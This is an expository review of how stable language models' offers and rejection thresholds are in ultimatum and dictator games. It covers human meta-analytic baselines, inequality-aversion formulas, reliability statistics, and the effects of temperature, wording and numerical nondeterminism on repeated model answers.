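# How stable are language models' fairness preferences? Offers and rejection thresholds across prompts, sampling settings and model versions

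## The ultimatum and dictator games, and how a language model plays them

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are two short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists use them to measure fairness preferences, meaning how much of their own money people will give up for a more equal split. Researchers have recently given the same tasks to large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and have used the answers to describe particular models as fair, generous or selfish. But a model can answer the same question many times, and its answers may change with the wording, the settings or the model version. The label "fair" describes the model itself only if its answers stay similar across these changes.

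### The rules and the human averages

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 100. If the proposer offers 30 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 70 and the responder gets 30. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the dictator decides the split and the other player cannot reject it.

A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer and may accept or reject an offer of 0, since both leave them with nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money, and who foresees this, offers the smallest amount the responder will accept, which is 0 or 1 if offers come in whole units. A dictator who cares only about money gives 0.

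*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that human proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Individual studies varied widely, with mean offers of 26% in a small Peruvian sample and 51% in a small Japanese one. For the dictator game, the usual reference is Engel's meta-study *Dictator games* (2011), in which dictators gave away about 28% on average and 64% of them gave something. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed it in 2014 and found it robust, except for its coding of experiments that let the dictator take money as well as give it.

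The responder's power to reject offers plausibly explains the gap between 40% and 28%. A proposer who expects responders to turn down low offers has a selfish reason to offer more, so an ultimatum offer reflects both generosity and caution. Dictator giving doesn't reflect this caution, because the recipient can't reject the offer.

The 16% rejection rate also depends on which offers the proposers made. Most recipients reject offers of 20% or less, according to the literature reviewed in *Social preferences across different populations*, but such offers are rare. In the experiments collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), fewer than 4% of 875 offers were below 20% of the sum. Strict responders can therefore produce a low rejection rate. Any comparison with a language model is also mismatched, because Oosterbeek and colleagues left out studies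 with no real money at stake, and a model never plays for real money.

### What a researcher sends to a model

A model's only information about the game comes from its prompt and whatever its training data contained about such experiments. The researcher has to write the prompt and make a choice about every part of it.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, used a short version. Their default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, was "You are a helpful assistant." In commercial products, the deploying company often writes the system prompt, which can run to pages. The user's message then set the task, in one wording: "Assume, you have 10$. Decide how to distribute them between you and a participant." The researchers could change the amount and currency without altering the rest of the message. They set the temperature,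 which controls how often a model gives its less likely answers, to 1.0. They also recorded each model's full version name, such as gpt-4.1-mini or deepseek-chat-v3-0324, because a brand like Claude or Gemini covers many models that differ in size and training. Their eight models came out between 2023 and 2025, and none is a leading system today.

The researchers wrote ten neutral wordings of the task and sent each one ten times, which gives at most 100 replies per condition. To extract numbers from the free-text replies, they sent each reply back to the model that wrote it and asked the model to restate it in JSON, a format with labelled fields. The model had to give the amount kept and the amount given, or mark the reply as a refusal. The researchers then discarded refusals and replies with an invalid format or invalid values.

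Discarding refusals is reasonable, but the average offer then covers only the occasions on which the model agreed to play. If a model refuses 30 times out of 100 and splits equally the other 70 times, its average offer is still 50%, so readers also need the refusal count. The conversion step can add errors too, because a model that misstates its own reply puts a false number into the data. Einwiller and colleagues considered using several judges but dropped the idea to keep the procedure simple.

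Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, left less to interpret by requiring every answer to fit a fixed structure. He tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models could add a reason in prose, but his software did not use this text to determine their behaviour. He ran them at a temperature of 0.7 and switched off the Qwen3 models' optional deliberation mode, a setting that studies have to report.

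An acceptance rate can also be calculated from the model's probabilities, without having it write an answer. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) described a scene in which Mr. Wagner has $10, keeps $6 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and ended the text just before her decision. They computed the probabilities that the model would continue with "accept" and with "reject", and divided each by their sum. If a model gives 0.60 to "accept" and 0.38 to "reject", the acceptance rate is 0.60/0.98, or about 61%. They call the sum, here 0.98, the validity rate, which is the probability that the model produces a usable answer. For text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, it was 99.5% in the ultimatum game. Aher and colleagues adjusted their wording until this rate was close to 1 and only then looked at the results, so that they could not choose the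 wording that gave the results they liked best. However, their prompt is about what a named person would do, not what the model itself would accept.

### Finding the rejection threshold

An offer is easy to record because the model states it. The rejection threshold, the lowest offer that a responder accepts, takes more work.

The quickest way to measure a rejection threshold is to ask the model for it, since one reply yields one threshold. Experimenters with human subjects call this a form of the strategy method, in which responders commit themselves before they see an offer. But as Oosterbeek and colleagues point out, a stated cutoff forces the responder into a consistent pattern. Someone who names 30 also accepts 31, 40 and 60, even if they would have rejected one of those offers when shown it separately. The method also seems to affect the result, because responders across the studies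 in their meta-analysis were less willing to accept an offer when experimenters used it.

Presenting a list of offers one at a time avoids the forced consistency. Bin Tareaf gave each model offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 out of 100, with twenty games at each. In his main experiment each model had played against itself, so a model that always proposed an equal split never received a low offer, and its threshold stayed unknown. With a fixed list, every model faces the same decisions. The precision depends on the gaps in the list. If a model rejects 25 and accepts 30, its threshold is above 25 and no higher than 30. A list can also show that a model has no threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, and Gemma-2, an older open model from Google, rejected essentially every offer, including 50.

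When a researcher repeats each offer, the model usually doesn't switch cleanly from rejecting to accepting as offers rise, so the researcher needs a rule to convert acceptance rates into a rejection threshold. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) used the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. They tested Gemma-7B, a small Google model from 2024, repeating each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1.

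The rule is simple, but it discards some information. A model that accepted an offer of 20 in 10% of trials, 30 in 55%, 40 in 45% and 50 in all of them would have a threshold of 30, even though it rejected 40 more often than it accepted it. A second model that always rejected 20 and always accepted 30 or more would have the same threshold, so telling the two apart requires the acceptance rate at each offer.

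### From a threshold to a weight on inequality

Researchers often go a step further and convert offers and thresholds into inequality-aversion parameters, which allow comparison across sums of different sizes. The standard conversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt, who assumed that some people care about their own payoff and also dislike unequal outcomes. For two players *i* and *j* with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of player *i* is

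Uᵢ(x) = xᵢ − αᵢ · max{xⱼ − xᵢ, 0} − βᵢ · max{xᵢ − xⱼ, 0}

The weight αᵢ applies when player *i* has less than the other player, and βᵢ applies when player *i* has more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that βᵢ ≤ αᵢ, so players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that 0 ≤ βᵢ < 1.

The threshold follows in a few lines. Set the sum to 1 and let the responder receive an offer *s* below one half. Accepting leaves the responder with *s* and the proposer with 1 − *s*, a gap of 1 − 2*s*, so the utility of accepting is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of 0. The responder accepts when

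s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, that is, s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold is 0.5/2 = 0.25 when α = 0.5 and 1/3 when α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α becomes. The responder always accepts offers of one half or more, because rejecting them would destroy the whole sum to remove an inequality in the responder's own favour.

Fehr and Schmidt chose the following distribution of α to fit the human ultimatum results. It is a rough assumption about a population, and they did not estimate α for each person.

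| Weight α | Share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 |
| 1 | 30% | 33 |
| 4 | 10% | 44 |

The table also shows that an ultimatum offer can be misleading evidence of fairness. With these responders, a proposer who offers 33 keeps 67 nine times out of ten, or about 60 on average. Offering 25 brings in only 45 on average, because 40% of responders refuse, and offering 44 brings in 56. A purely selfish proposer would therefore give away a third in the ultimatum game but nothing in the dictator game, where no one can refuse.

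The formula predicts that a dictator will split the money equally if β is above 0.5 and give nothing if β is below 0.5. But in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute this prediction of their linear version, and they suggest a curved penalty for being ahead, which would allow intermediate gifts.

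Solving the threshold formula for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), where *s* is the measured threshold as a share of the pool. This estimate is unreliable when pools are small. Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B divide pools of 2 to 10 units in whole numbers, found a threshold close to 1 unit, and reported α of about 0.454 and β of about 0.542. A threshold of 1 unit implies an α of 0.125 in a pool of 10 and 0.5 in a pool of 4. But a responder with α = 0 would show the same threshold, since 1 is the smallest positive offer. Much of the reported aversion to having less may therefore come from the size of the pools. The estimate of β is doubtful for a different reason, which is that it relies on ultimatum offers, and a proposer can offer more out of caution as easily as out of generosity.

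### What "the model is fair" can mean

One equal split is not enough evidence to call a model fair, because at any temperature above zero the model's next answer may differ.

An average over many answers is better evidence, but a mean offer of 50 can come from a hundred equal splits or from fifty offers of 0 and fifty of 100. Human averages can be just as misleading. In a study by Andreoni and Miller, roughly 40% of dictators gave nothing and another 40% gave half, so the average described few of them. Among people, the spread comes mostly from differences between individuals, whereas a wide spread across a hundred replies from one model means that the model itself is inconsistent.

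Predicting a model's behaviour requires evidence of a stable tendency, meaning that the model makes the same offers and applies the same rejection threshold, within a stated tolerance, when the question is reworded, the system prompt changes or a new version is released. An average over many replies to a single prompt cannot establish this. A fairness profile covers both proposing and responding, so each needs to be measured separately. In Bin Tareaf's 2026 data, Gemma-2 offered 22% of the sum with hardly any variation between runs, but as a responder it rejected nearly every offer, including equal splits. These rejections could not have been predicted from its offers.

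## How reliability is measured when the respondent is a language model

Psychologists call a measurement reliable when repeating it gives much the same result. A researcher can repeat a measurement on a language model by asking the same question again, rewording it, asking several related questions, or putting the question to a newer version of the model. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a claim that its offers are reliable is incomplete unless the check is specified.

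### What changes between two measurements

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements made with the same instrument. With people, an experimenter retests the same subjects after some weeks, and their answers differ because of mood, memory or a change of mind. A model usually retains nothing between sessions, so a delay makes no difference unless the company has changed the model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore defines test-retest reliability for models as consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Answers differ between runs mainly because the software draws each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities.

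Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or as many as are needed to estimate the average to a precision chosen beforehand. Each run needs a fresh session, since earlier answers would otherwise become part of the prompt. Researchers also have to check that no software between them and the model returns stored replies, which would look like perfect reliability. A temperature of 0 makes the model pick its most probable word, which removes most random variation. Even then, Lin notes, answers can differ because of rounding in the computation and unannounced updates, and testing at this setting doesn't measure how answers change with the prompt's wording.

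Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between answers to different wordings of the same question. For models, Lin proposes rephrasing a statement as a question, switching the answer labels from letters to numbers, reordering the options, and changing the punctuation. None of these changes should matter to someone who understands the task.

Other prompt changes look harmless but alter the question. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, consider responders who receive a low offer either from another person or from a random device. Responders who dislike inequality should reject both offers. Responders who punish unkindness should reject only the person's offer, because a random device has no intentions, so their behaviour changes although their preference is stable. Replacing "another player" with "a computer" in a prompt therefore changes the question,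 and a different answer is not evidence of low parallel-forms reliability.

Internal consistency is the agreement among several questions meant to measure the same thing, such as dictator games with pools of 10, 50 and 1,000. Ultimatum offers don't obviously belong in that set, since they also reflect caution about rejection. A model that answers all the questions in one conversation can seem more consistent than it is. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that each answer influences the ones after it, so the agreement may come from the conversation rather than a lasting tendency. Asking each question in a new session avoids this.

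Version stability is the agreement between measurements made on successive releases or updates of a model. It has no real counterpart in tests on people, because a human subject can't be replaced by a different one under the same name. Evidence of reliability applies to the version tested, so researchers have to collect it again for the next one.

### Why human coefficients need many people

Researchers usually measure test-retest reliability in people with a correlation. Each person provides two scores, and the correlation is high if those who scored above average the first time also did the second time. It depends on how large the lasting differences between people are relative to the noise in their answers. A single respondent provides only one pair of scores, so the correlation cannot be calculated.

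A hundred replies from one model to one prompt don't solve this problem, because they differ only by chance. Sorted into fifty pairs, they would show a correlation close to zero, even if the model's offers always fell between 48 and 52. Replies aren't separate participants for other statistical purposes either. In the 2027 review, Lin lists treating 1,000 replies as 1,000 participants as a common error, because it makes confidence intervals far too narrow.

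One option is to treat a set of models as the population. The reliability coefficient then indicates whether the test can distinguish between these models. Estimating it requires a reasonable number of models, and its value depends on which ones the researcher picks.

The alternative is to treat one model as a single case and report how far its answers spread, in points of the offer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) took this view in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They left out two standard tools, factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha (the usual coefficient of internal consistency), because both need a sample of individuals and it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Some researchers have created a sample by giving one model many personas (descriptions of people to act as), but Jung and colleagues object that the result may depend on which personas are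 chosen.

### Separating wording from chance

When a researcher has a set of models, a single formula can show how much each source of disagreement contributes. Suppose every model answers the same wordings, several times each. Some models offer more than others on average, and the variance of these averages is Vm. Some wordings raise one model's offer and lower another's, which gives the model-by-wording variance, Vmw. Finally, one model gives different replies to one wording, and the variance between these repeats is Ve. With nw wordings and nr repeats per wording,

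reliability = Vm / (Vm + Vmw/nw + Ve/(nw × nr))

This ratio is a standard result from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that splits measurement error by its causes. The numerator is the differences the researcher wants to measure, and the denominator is those differences plus the error that remains after averaging. Using more wordings reduces both error terms, but repeating the same wordings more times reduces only the last one.

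Suppose, as an invented example, that offers are measured as shares of the pool and that the variance is 0.006 between models (Vm), 0.010 for the interaction between model and wording (Vmw), and 0.002 between repeats (Ve). Taking square roots gives the standard deviations. Models differ from each other by about 8 percentage points, a change of wording moves a model by about 10 points relative to the others, and repeats vary by about 4.5 points.

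| Wordings | Repeats per wording | Replies per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |

Asking one wording 100 times instead of once raises the reliability only from 0.33 to 0.37, and further repeats cannot raise it above 0.375. Asking ten wordings once each raises it to 0.83 with a tenth as many replies.

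A test-retest study that uses only one wording can't show how much the results depend on that wording. If a researcher asked the same wording twice and correlated the two sets of answers across models, the wording's effect on each model would appear both times and count as a lasting difference between models. The expected correlation is (Vm + Vmw)/(Vm + Vmw + Ve), which is 0.016/0.018, or 0.89. Here Vm is the variance between models, Vmw is the variance from wording affecting models differently, and Ve is the remaining variance. If the same models were instead asked two different wordings once each, the expected correlation would be 0.33. A high test-retest correlation therefore doesn't show that differences between models would hold under another wording.

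The formula leaves out any effect that a wording has on all models alike. If one wording raises every offer by 10 points, the order of the models and the differences between their offers stay the same, so comparisons between models are unaffected. But the wording does change the estimate of how much each model gives. To assess the reliability of that estimate, the researcher has to add the variance of the shared wording effect, divided by nw, to the denominator.

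The choice of models affects reliability just as much. If adding some models that give nothing raises Vm from 0.006 to 0.024, the reliability of one wording asked once doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, even though no model has become steadier. Vm is also hard to estimate from a small set of models. With eight models, the number that Einwiller and colleagues tested, the standard error of the variance between model averages is about half of that variance, assuming the averages are normally distributed.

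The same reasoning gives an error margin for a single model from the example, if we ignore wording effects shared by all models. If the model is asked one wording 100 times, the standard error calculated from the repeats is √(0.002/100), or about half a point. But another wording would typically move the average by 10 points. With ten wordings asked ten times each, the standard error is √(0.010/10 + 0.002/100), or about 3 points. This larger figure is more realistic because it includes the uncertainty about wording.

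### Reliability limits what a study can find

Low reliability also hides real relationships. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models that give more in the dictator game also give better advice on sharing an inheritance. Noise in the dictator offers weakens the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Even if the advice measure is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the dictator offers' reliability, except by chance. Lin calculates a ceiling of about 0.63 for a reliability of 0.40.

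The second measure is rarely perfectly reliable. If both measures have a reliability of 0.40, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.24, and a study with a dozen models would probably miss it. A weak correlation between two fairness tasks may therefore mean that fairness doesn't carry over from one task to the other, or only that the researcher used too few wordings.

High reliability doesn't show that a test measures fairness. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time. A model trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game might likewise offer 50 every time because that is the familiar answer. The offer would be perfectly repeatable but might have little to do with how the model divides things outside the game.

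### When the coefficient gives the wrong impression

The reliability coefficient is undefined if every model offers 50 under every wording and in every repeat. Behaviour is then perfectly stable, but all three variances are 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The coefficient is also misleading when models are similar but not identical. If the models' averages differ by a third of a point and each model's answers vary by half a point, the reliability of a single answer is about 0.3, even though the offers are the same for most purposes. Among models trained to give similar answers, a low coefficient may only mean that the models differ little.

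Conversely, a reliability coefficient can be high even when every model's offer has changed. If five models offer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each offers 10 less after an update, the correlation between the two rounds is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores a shift that affects every model equally. An intraclass correlation can count such shifts as error, but here it falls only to 0.83, which researchers would still call good even though one model now offers nothing.

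Both problems come from measuring stability relative to the differences between models. An equivalence test avoids this by checking whether two averages differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the difference is at or above the upper margin and one of the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower margin. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they declare the averages equivalent. This amounts to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lie entirely within the margins.

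Suppose a model offers an average of 42 under one system prompt and 40 under another, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. If the standard error of the difference is 1 point, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which is within the margin, so the averages are equivalent. An ordinary significance test on the same data would detect the difference, which is real but small. If the standard error is 4 points, the interval runs from −4.6 to 8.6. The difference is then not significant on the ordinary test, and a careless reader might take this as proof of stability, but the equivalence test is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond the margin.

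The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the researcher needs to justify it. With a margin of 10 points, rejection thresholds of 25 and 33 would count as equivalent. But under the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for human responders, 30% of people accept an offer of 33 and refuse one of 25. The standard error also has to reflect the number of prompt wordings. If it is calculated from 1,000 replies to a single wording, it will be tiny, and the test will only establish that this wording gives repeatable answers.

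A model that always offers 50 has the same average offer as one that offers 0 half the time and 100 the other half. To tell them apart, researchers can compare the full distributions of offers. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in offers that would turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 50 points, because every offer would have to move by 50. Total variation distance is the share of replies that would have to change, which here is 100%. It ignores the size of the change, so it would also be 100% between a model that always offers 49 and one that always offers 50. The Wasserstein distance is therefore usually more informative for offers of money.

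Even two batches of replies to the same prompt will differ somewhat by chance. The researcher needs to measure this difference first and then check whether a new wording produces a larger one.

The natural way to compare responders is by their acceptance rates at each offer. The two models in the earlier example share a threshold of 30 under the majority rule, but their acceptance rates at offers of 20, 30, 40 and 50 differ by 10, 45, 55 and 0 percentage points, an average of 27.5.

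### How stable people's choices are

A model's stability is easier to judge when compared with people's. Several studies have had the same people divide money more than once. In a classroom experiment described in *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, students divided €5 in October 2010 and again in May 2011. Other studies used many decisions per person. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* repeated the slider test every month for half a year. The test is a series of choices about how to divide money between oneself and another person. Fehr and Charness review further studies that estimated how much weight each person gave to inequality or to the other player's payoff.

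| What people did | People | Interval | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made one dictator gift | 129 students | 7 months | 0.33 | *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio* |
| Made many choices, giving two estimated weights | 196 students | 3 months | 0.48 and 0.56 | Fehr and Charness |
| Made many choices, giving two estimated parameters | 415 Swiss residents | 3 years | 0.46 and 0.43 (ranks) | Fehr and Charness |
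| Completed the slider test | 495 people | up to 6 months | at least 0.66 | *Assessing the test-retest reliability* |

The single gift has the lowest correlation, which fits Fehr and Charness's warning that one choice contains a lot of noise and can make a preference look less stable than it is. The slider study also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.78, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.90 that, according to Lin, psychologists commonly expect from established tests. The other results in the table are well below that range.

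In the Swiss study, people made the same choice three years later in about 55% of cases, and the same or a neighbouring choice in 67%. The study also sorted people into altruistic, inequality-averse and selfish types, and 68% stayed in the same type. Of those classed as selfish in 2017, only 60% were classed as selfish again in 2020. In a German panel of 2,583 people, 60% were in the same type, out of four, after two years. People's fairness preferences are therefore only moderately stable, so a model doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to be as stable as people are.

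The human figures come from retests months or years apart, whereas a model can answer the same prompt twice within a minute. Agreement between the model's answers should therefore be far higher than 0.5, and if it is, that doesn't show that the model's preferences are more stable than a person's. The human retests also kept the question the same, so they provide no baseline for the effect of changing the wording.

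Average giving can also drop sharply between sessions. The students who divided €5 gave 32.4% the first time and 17.8% the second. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017) found an even larger change among the 35 dictators who attended all three of its sessions, held four weeks apart. In one set of games, both players started with 500 cents and the dictator could take up to 500 from the other player. The average amount taken rose from 301.8 cents to 425.4 and then to 496.4. By the third session almost everyone took nearly everything, which left hardly any differences between people for a correlation to measure.

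Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two explanations for why dictators gave less in later sessions. The dictators may have been generous at first because they thought the experimenter expected it, and stopped once they saw that nobody reacted. Or they may have felt that their earlier generosity entitled them to be selfish. Both explanations require memory of the earlier session. A model in a fresh session has no such memory, so a comparable fall in its offers would have to come from chance, a changed setting or a new version.

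None of the studies in the table retested ultimatum offers or rejection thresholds. The nearest evidence in Fehr and Charness's review comes from survey questions about negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unkind treatment. Answers from 2007, 2009 and 2010 correlated at only 0.21 to 0.32. Brosig-Koch and colleagues also describe an ultimatum experiment in which responders made a decision, filled out a questionnaire and could then change their minds. Their rejection rate was lower than that of responders without a second chance, so some people reverse a rejection after even a short pause. The human benchmark for the stability of thresholds is therefore much weaker than the one for giving.

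### What questionnaires given to models have shown

Researchers have tested language models' reliability more on psychological questionnaires than in bargaining games. The results are mixed, and most come from models that have since been replaced.

In 2025, Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most were open-weight, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but the set also included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each questionnaire five times and measured the share of answers that stayed the same after a change to the prompt. When items were reworded, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who had answered both versions. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt also had little effect, with most models keeping at least 75% of their answers.

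Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire. The options still meant the same thing, so nearly all answers should have stayed the same. A single reliability figure for each model, averaged over all the changes, would have hidden how much more this one affected the answers.

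Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare people and models directly in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. They gave 60 people seven versions of two personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. They then ran the same questionnaires 100 times each on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3/R1, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGLM3-6B, reported means and variances, and concluded that the models were much more variable than the people. But a correlation across 60 people and a variance within one model are different quantities, and can't be converted into each other without further data. They also say they kept the random seeds fixed, which would normally reduce the variation between runs, so it is unclear what their variances measure.

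According to Lin's review, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a personality questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and its scores stayed stable across two versions of the model. The scores still shifted when prompts assigned the model a personality or a character. Lin also cites Oh and Demberg, who found in 2025 that small changes to answer labels and other details could make models change their moral judgements more than 70% of the time. These findings are compatible because the first study kept the questionnaire's wording fixed over time, while the second changed the wording.

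## Repeating one question: sampling noise, temperature and answer format

The simplest reliability check is to send a model the same prompt a hundred times and see how much its answers vary. The variation depends partly on the model and partly on the temperature, which the researcher can set, so the same model can look steady in one study and erratic in another.

### How temperature changes the answers

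A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Dividing the scores by the temperature, T, raises the odds of one token against another to the power 1/T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model offers 50 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, and that each offer is a single token. The odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.3 they become 4 to the power 3.33, or about 102 to 1. At a temperature of 2 they shrink to the square root of 4, or 2 to 1. The formula doesn't work at 0, where the software takes the most probable token.

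| Temperature | Probability of offering 50 | Average offer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 49.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 46.7 | 4.7 |

Temperature changes the average offer as well as the spread. A temperature of 0 also hides how close a decision was, because a model that gives an offer of 50 a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will both offer 50 every time.

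Rejection thresholds are less affected. If a responder answers with a single token, "accept" or "reject", temperature doesn't change its threshold under the majority rule, because odds above 1 stay above 1 at any positive temperature. The acceptance rates still change. Suppose a model accepts offers of 20, 30 and 40 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1. The rates become 0.06, 0.69 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.33, 0.55 and 0.75 at a temperature of 2. The threshold is 30 in all three cases, but the model looks less decisive as the temperature rises.

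This arithmetic is exact only for one-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the software samples every token of that reasoning at the chosen temperature, and a difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

The rounding mentioned earlier can change a model's answers even at a temperature of 0, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains how. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the service is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on different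 text. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on batches as a primary reason most commercial services give varying answers.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, doesn't remove the rounding differences, but they seem to be rare in practice. In thousands of fixed-seed replies collected from OpenAI's service for *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), only a small number of token positions diverged.

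Rounding affects a fairness measurement more when the model is less certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of hardware and batch sizes. Rounding had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. It should therefore have little effect on an equal split that a model almost always offers, but it may change the model's reply to an offer near its rejection threshold.

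Long reasoning seems to make numerical nondeterminism worse, perhaps because it gives small differences more chances to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much mathematics competition scores varied for numerical reasons alone. At a common 16-bit precision, the standard deviation was 7 to 13 percentage points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, depending on batch size, and under 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

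### A hundred answers from each of four models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated answers from GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. None is a leading model in late 2026. Each model acted as dictator, ultimatum proposer and ultimatum responder with $100 at stake. It also played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared project, and a bomb risk game, in which players earn more by opening more boxes but lose everything if one contains a bomb.

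The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The user messages contained a greeting, the rules and an example in which one player kept $60 and the other received $40. Responders had to name the smallest amount they would accept. The researchers ran each model at its default temperature and kept asking until they had 100 valid answers per model in each of the five scenarios. The human comparison data came from an earlier study by Mei and colleagues.

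| | Temperature | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Rejection threshold | Normalised spread, all five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | above humans, always $50 | no reported difference | below humans, always $1 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | above humans | no reported difference | no reported difference | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | no reported difference | no reported difference | below humans | 0.218 |
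| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | above humans | above humans | below humans | 0.110 |
| Humans | – | – | – | – | 0.231 |

In each role, dictator and responder, GPT-4o gave the same answer all hundred times. But a model that gave a different answer 3% of the time would also produce a hundred identical answers in about one test out of twenty.

The two answers are hard to explain by a single attitude to inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving half as dictator requires a β (the weight on having more than the other player) of at least 0.5, while accepting as little as $1 out of $100 implies an α (the weight on having less) of at most about 0.01. Their model assumes that β is no larger than α, so no player who fits it would give both answers. GPT-4o may have been reproducing a familiar answer to each of these well-known games.

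Wang and colleagues calculated the normalised spread by dividing the standard deviation of the answers in each scenario by the range of allowed answers, then averaging over all five scenarios. GPT-4o's overall figure was 0.054, but its answers as dictator and responder didn't vary, so its other three scenarios must have averaged 0.09. DeepSeek-V3 consistently contributed half in the public goods game and opened half of the boxes in the bomb game, so its variation came mainly from the bargaining roles. Its lower overall figure therefore doesn't show that it was steadier than GPT-4o when dividing money.

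The models also ran at different default temperatures, which complicates the comparison. In the worked example above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 1, so DeepSeek-V3 might have varied more at GPT-4o's setting. But the two smaller models varied more than GPT-4o despite running at lower temperatures, so temperature can't explain that difference.

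Llama's figure is close to the human one, but it comes from a single model. Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among humans. A model passed if its answer was at least as common in more than half of the draws. GPT-4o passed in every game, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen each failed in one, and Llama failed in two. But a model that always gave the most common human answer would pass every time, even though its answers would not vary as people's do.

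### Free answers and lists of options

Wang and colleagues then changed one part of the prompt at a time. For each combination of model, scenario and change, they used a t-test to compare the average answer with the average for the original prompt, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Their sensitivity score is the share of tests that remained significant at the 5% level.

In one variation, the model chose from 21 listed options instead of naming any amount. The options ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, except in the public goods game, where they ran from 0 to 20 in steps of 1. Of the 20 tests, one for each model in each scenario, 11 (55%) found a significant difference between the two formats. Parallel-forms reliability was therefore weak, since the rules and payoffs hadn't changed.

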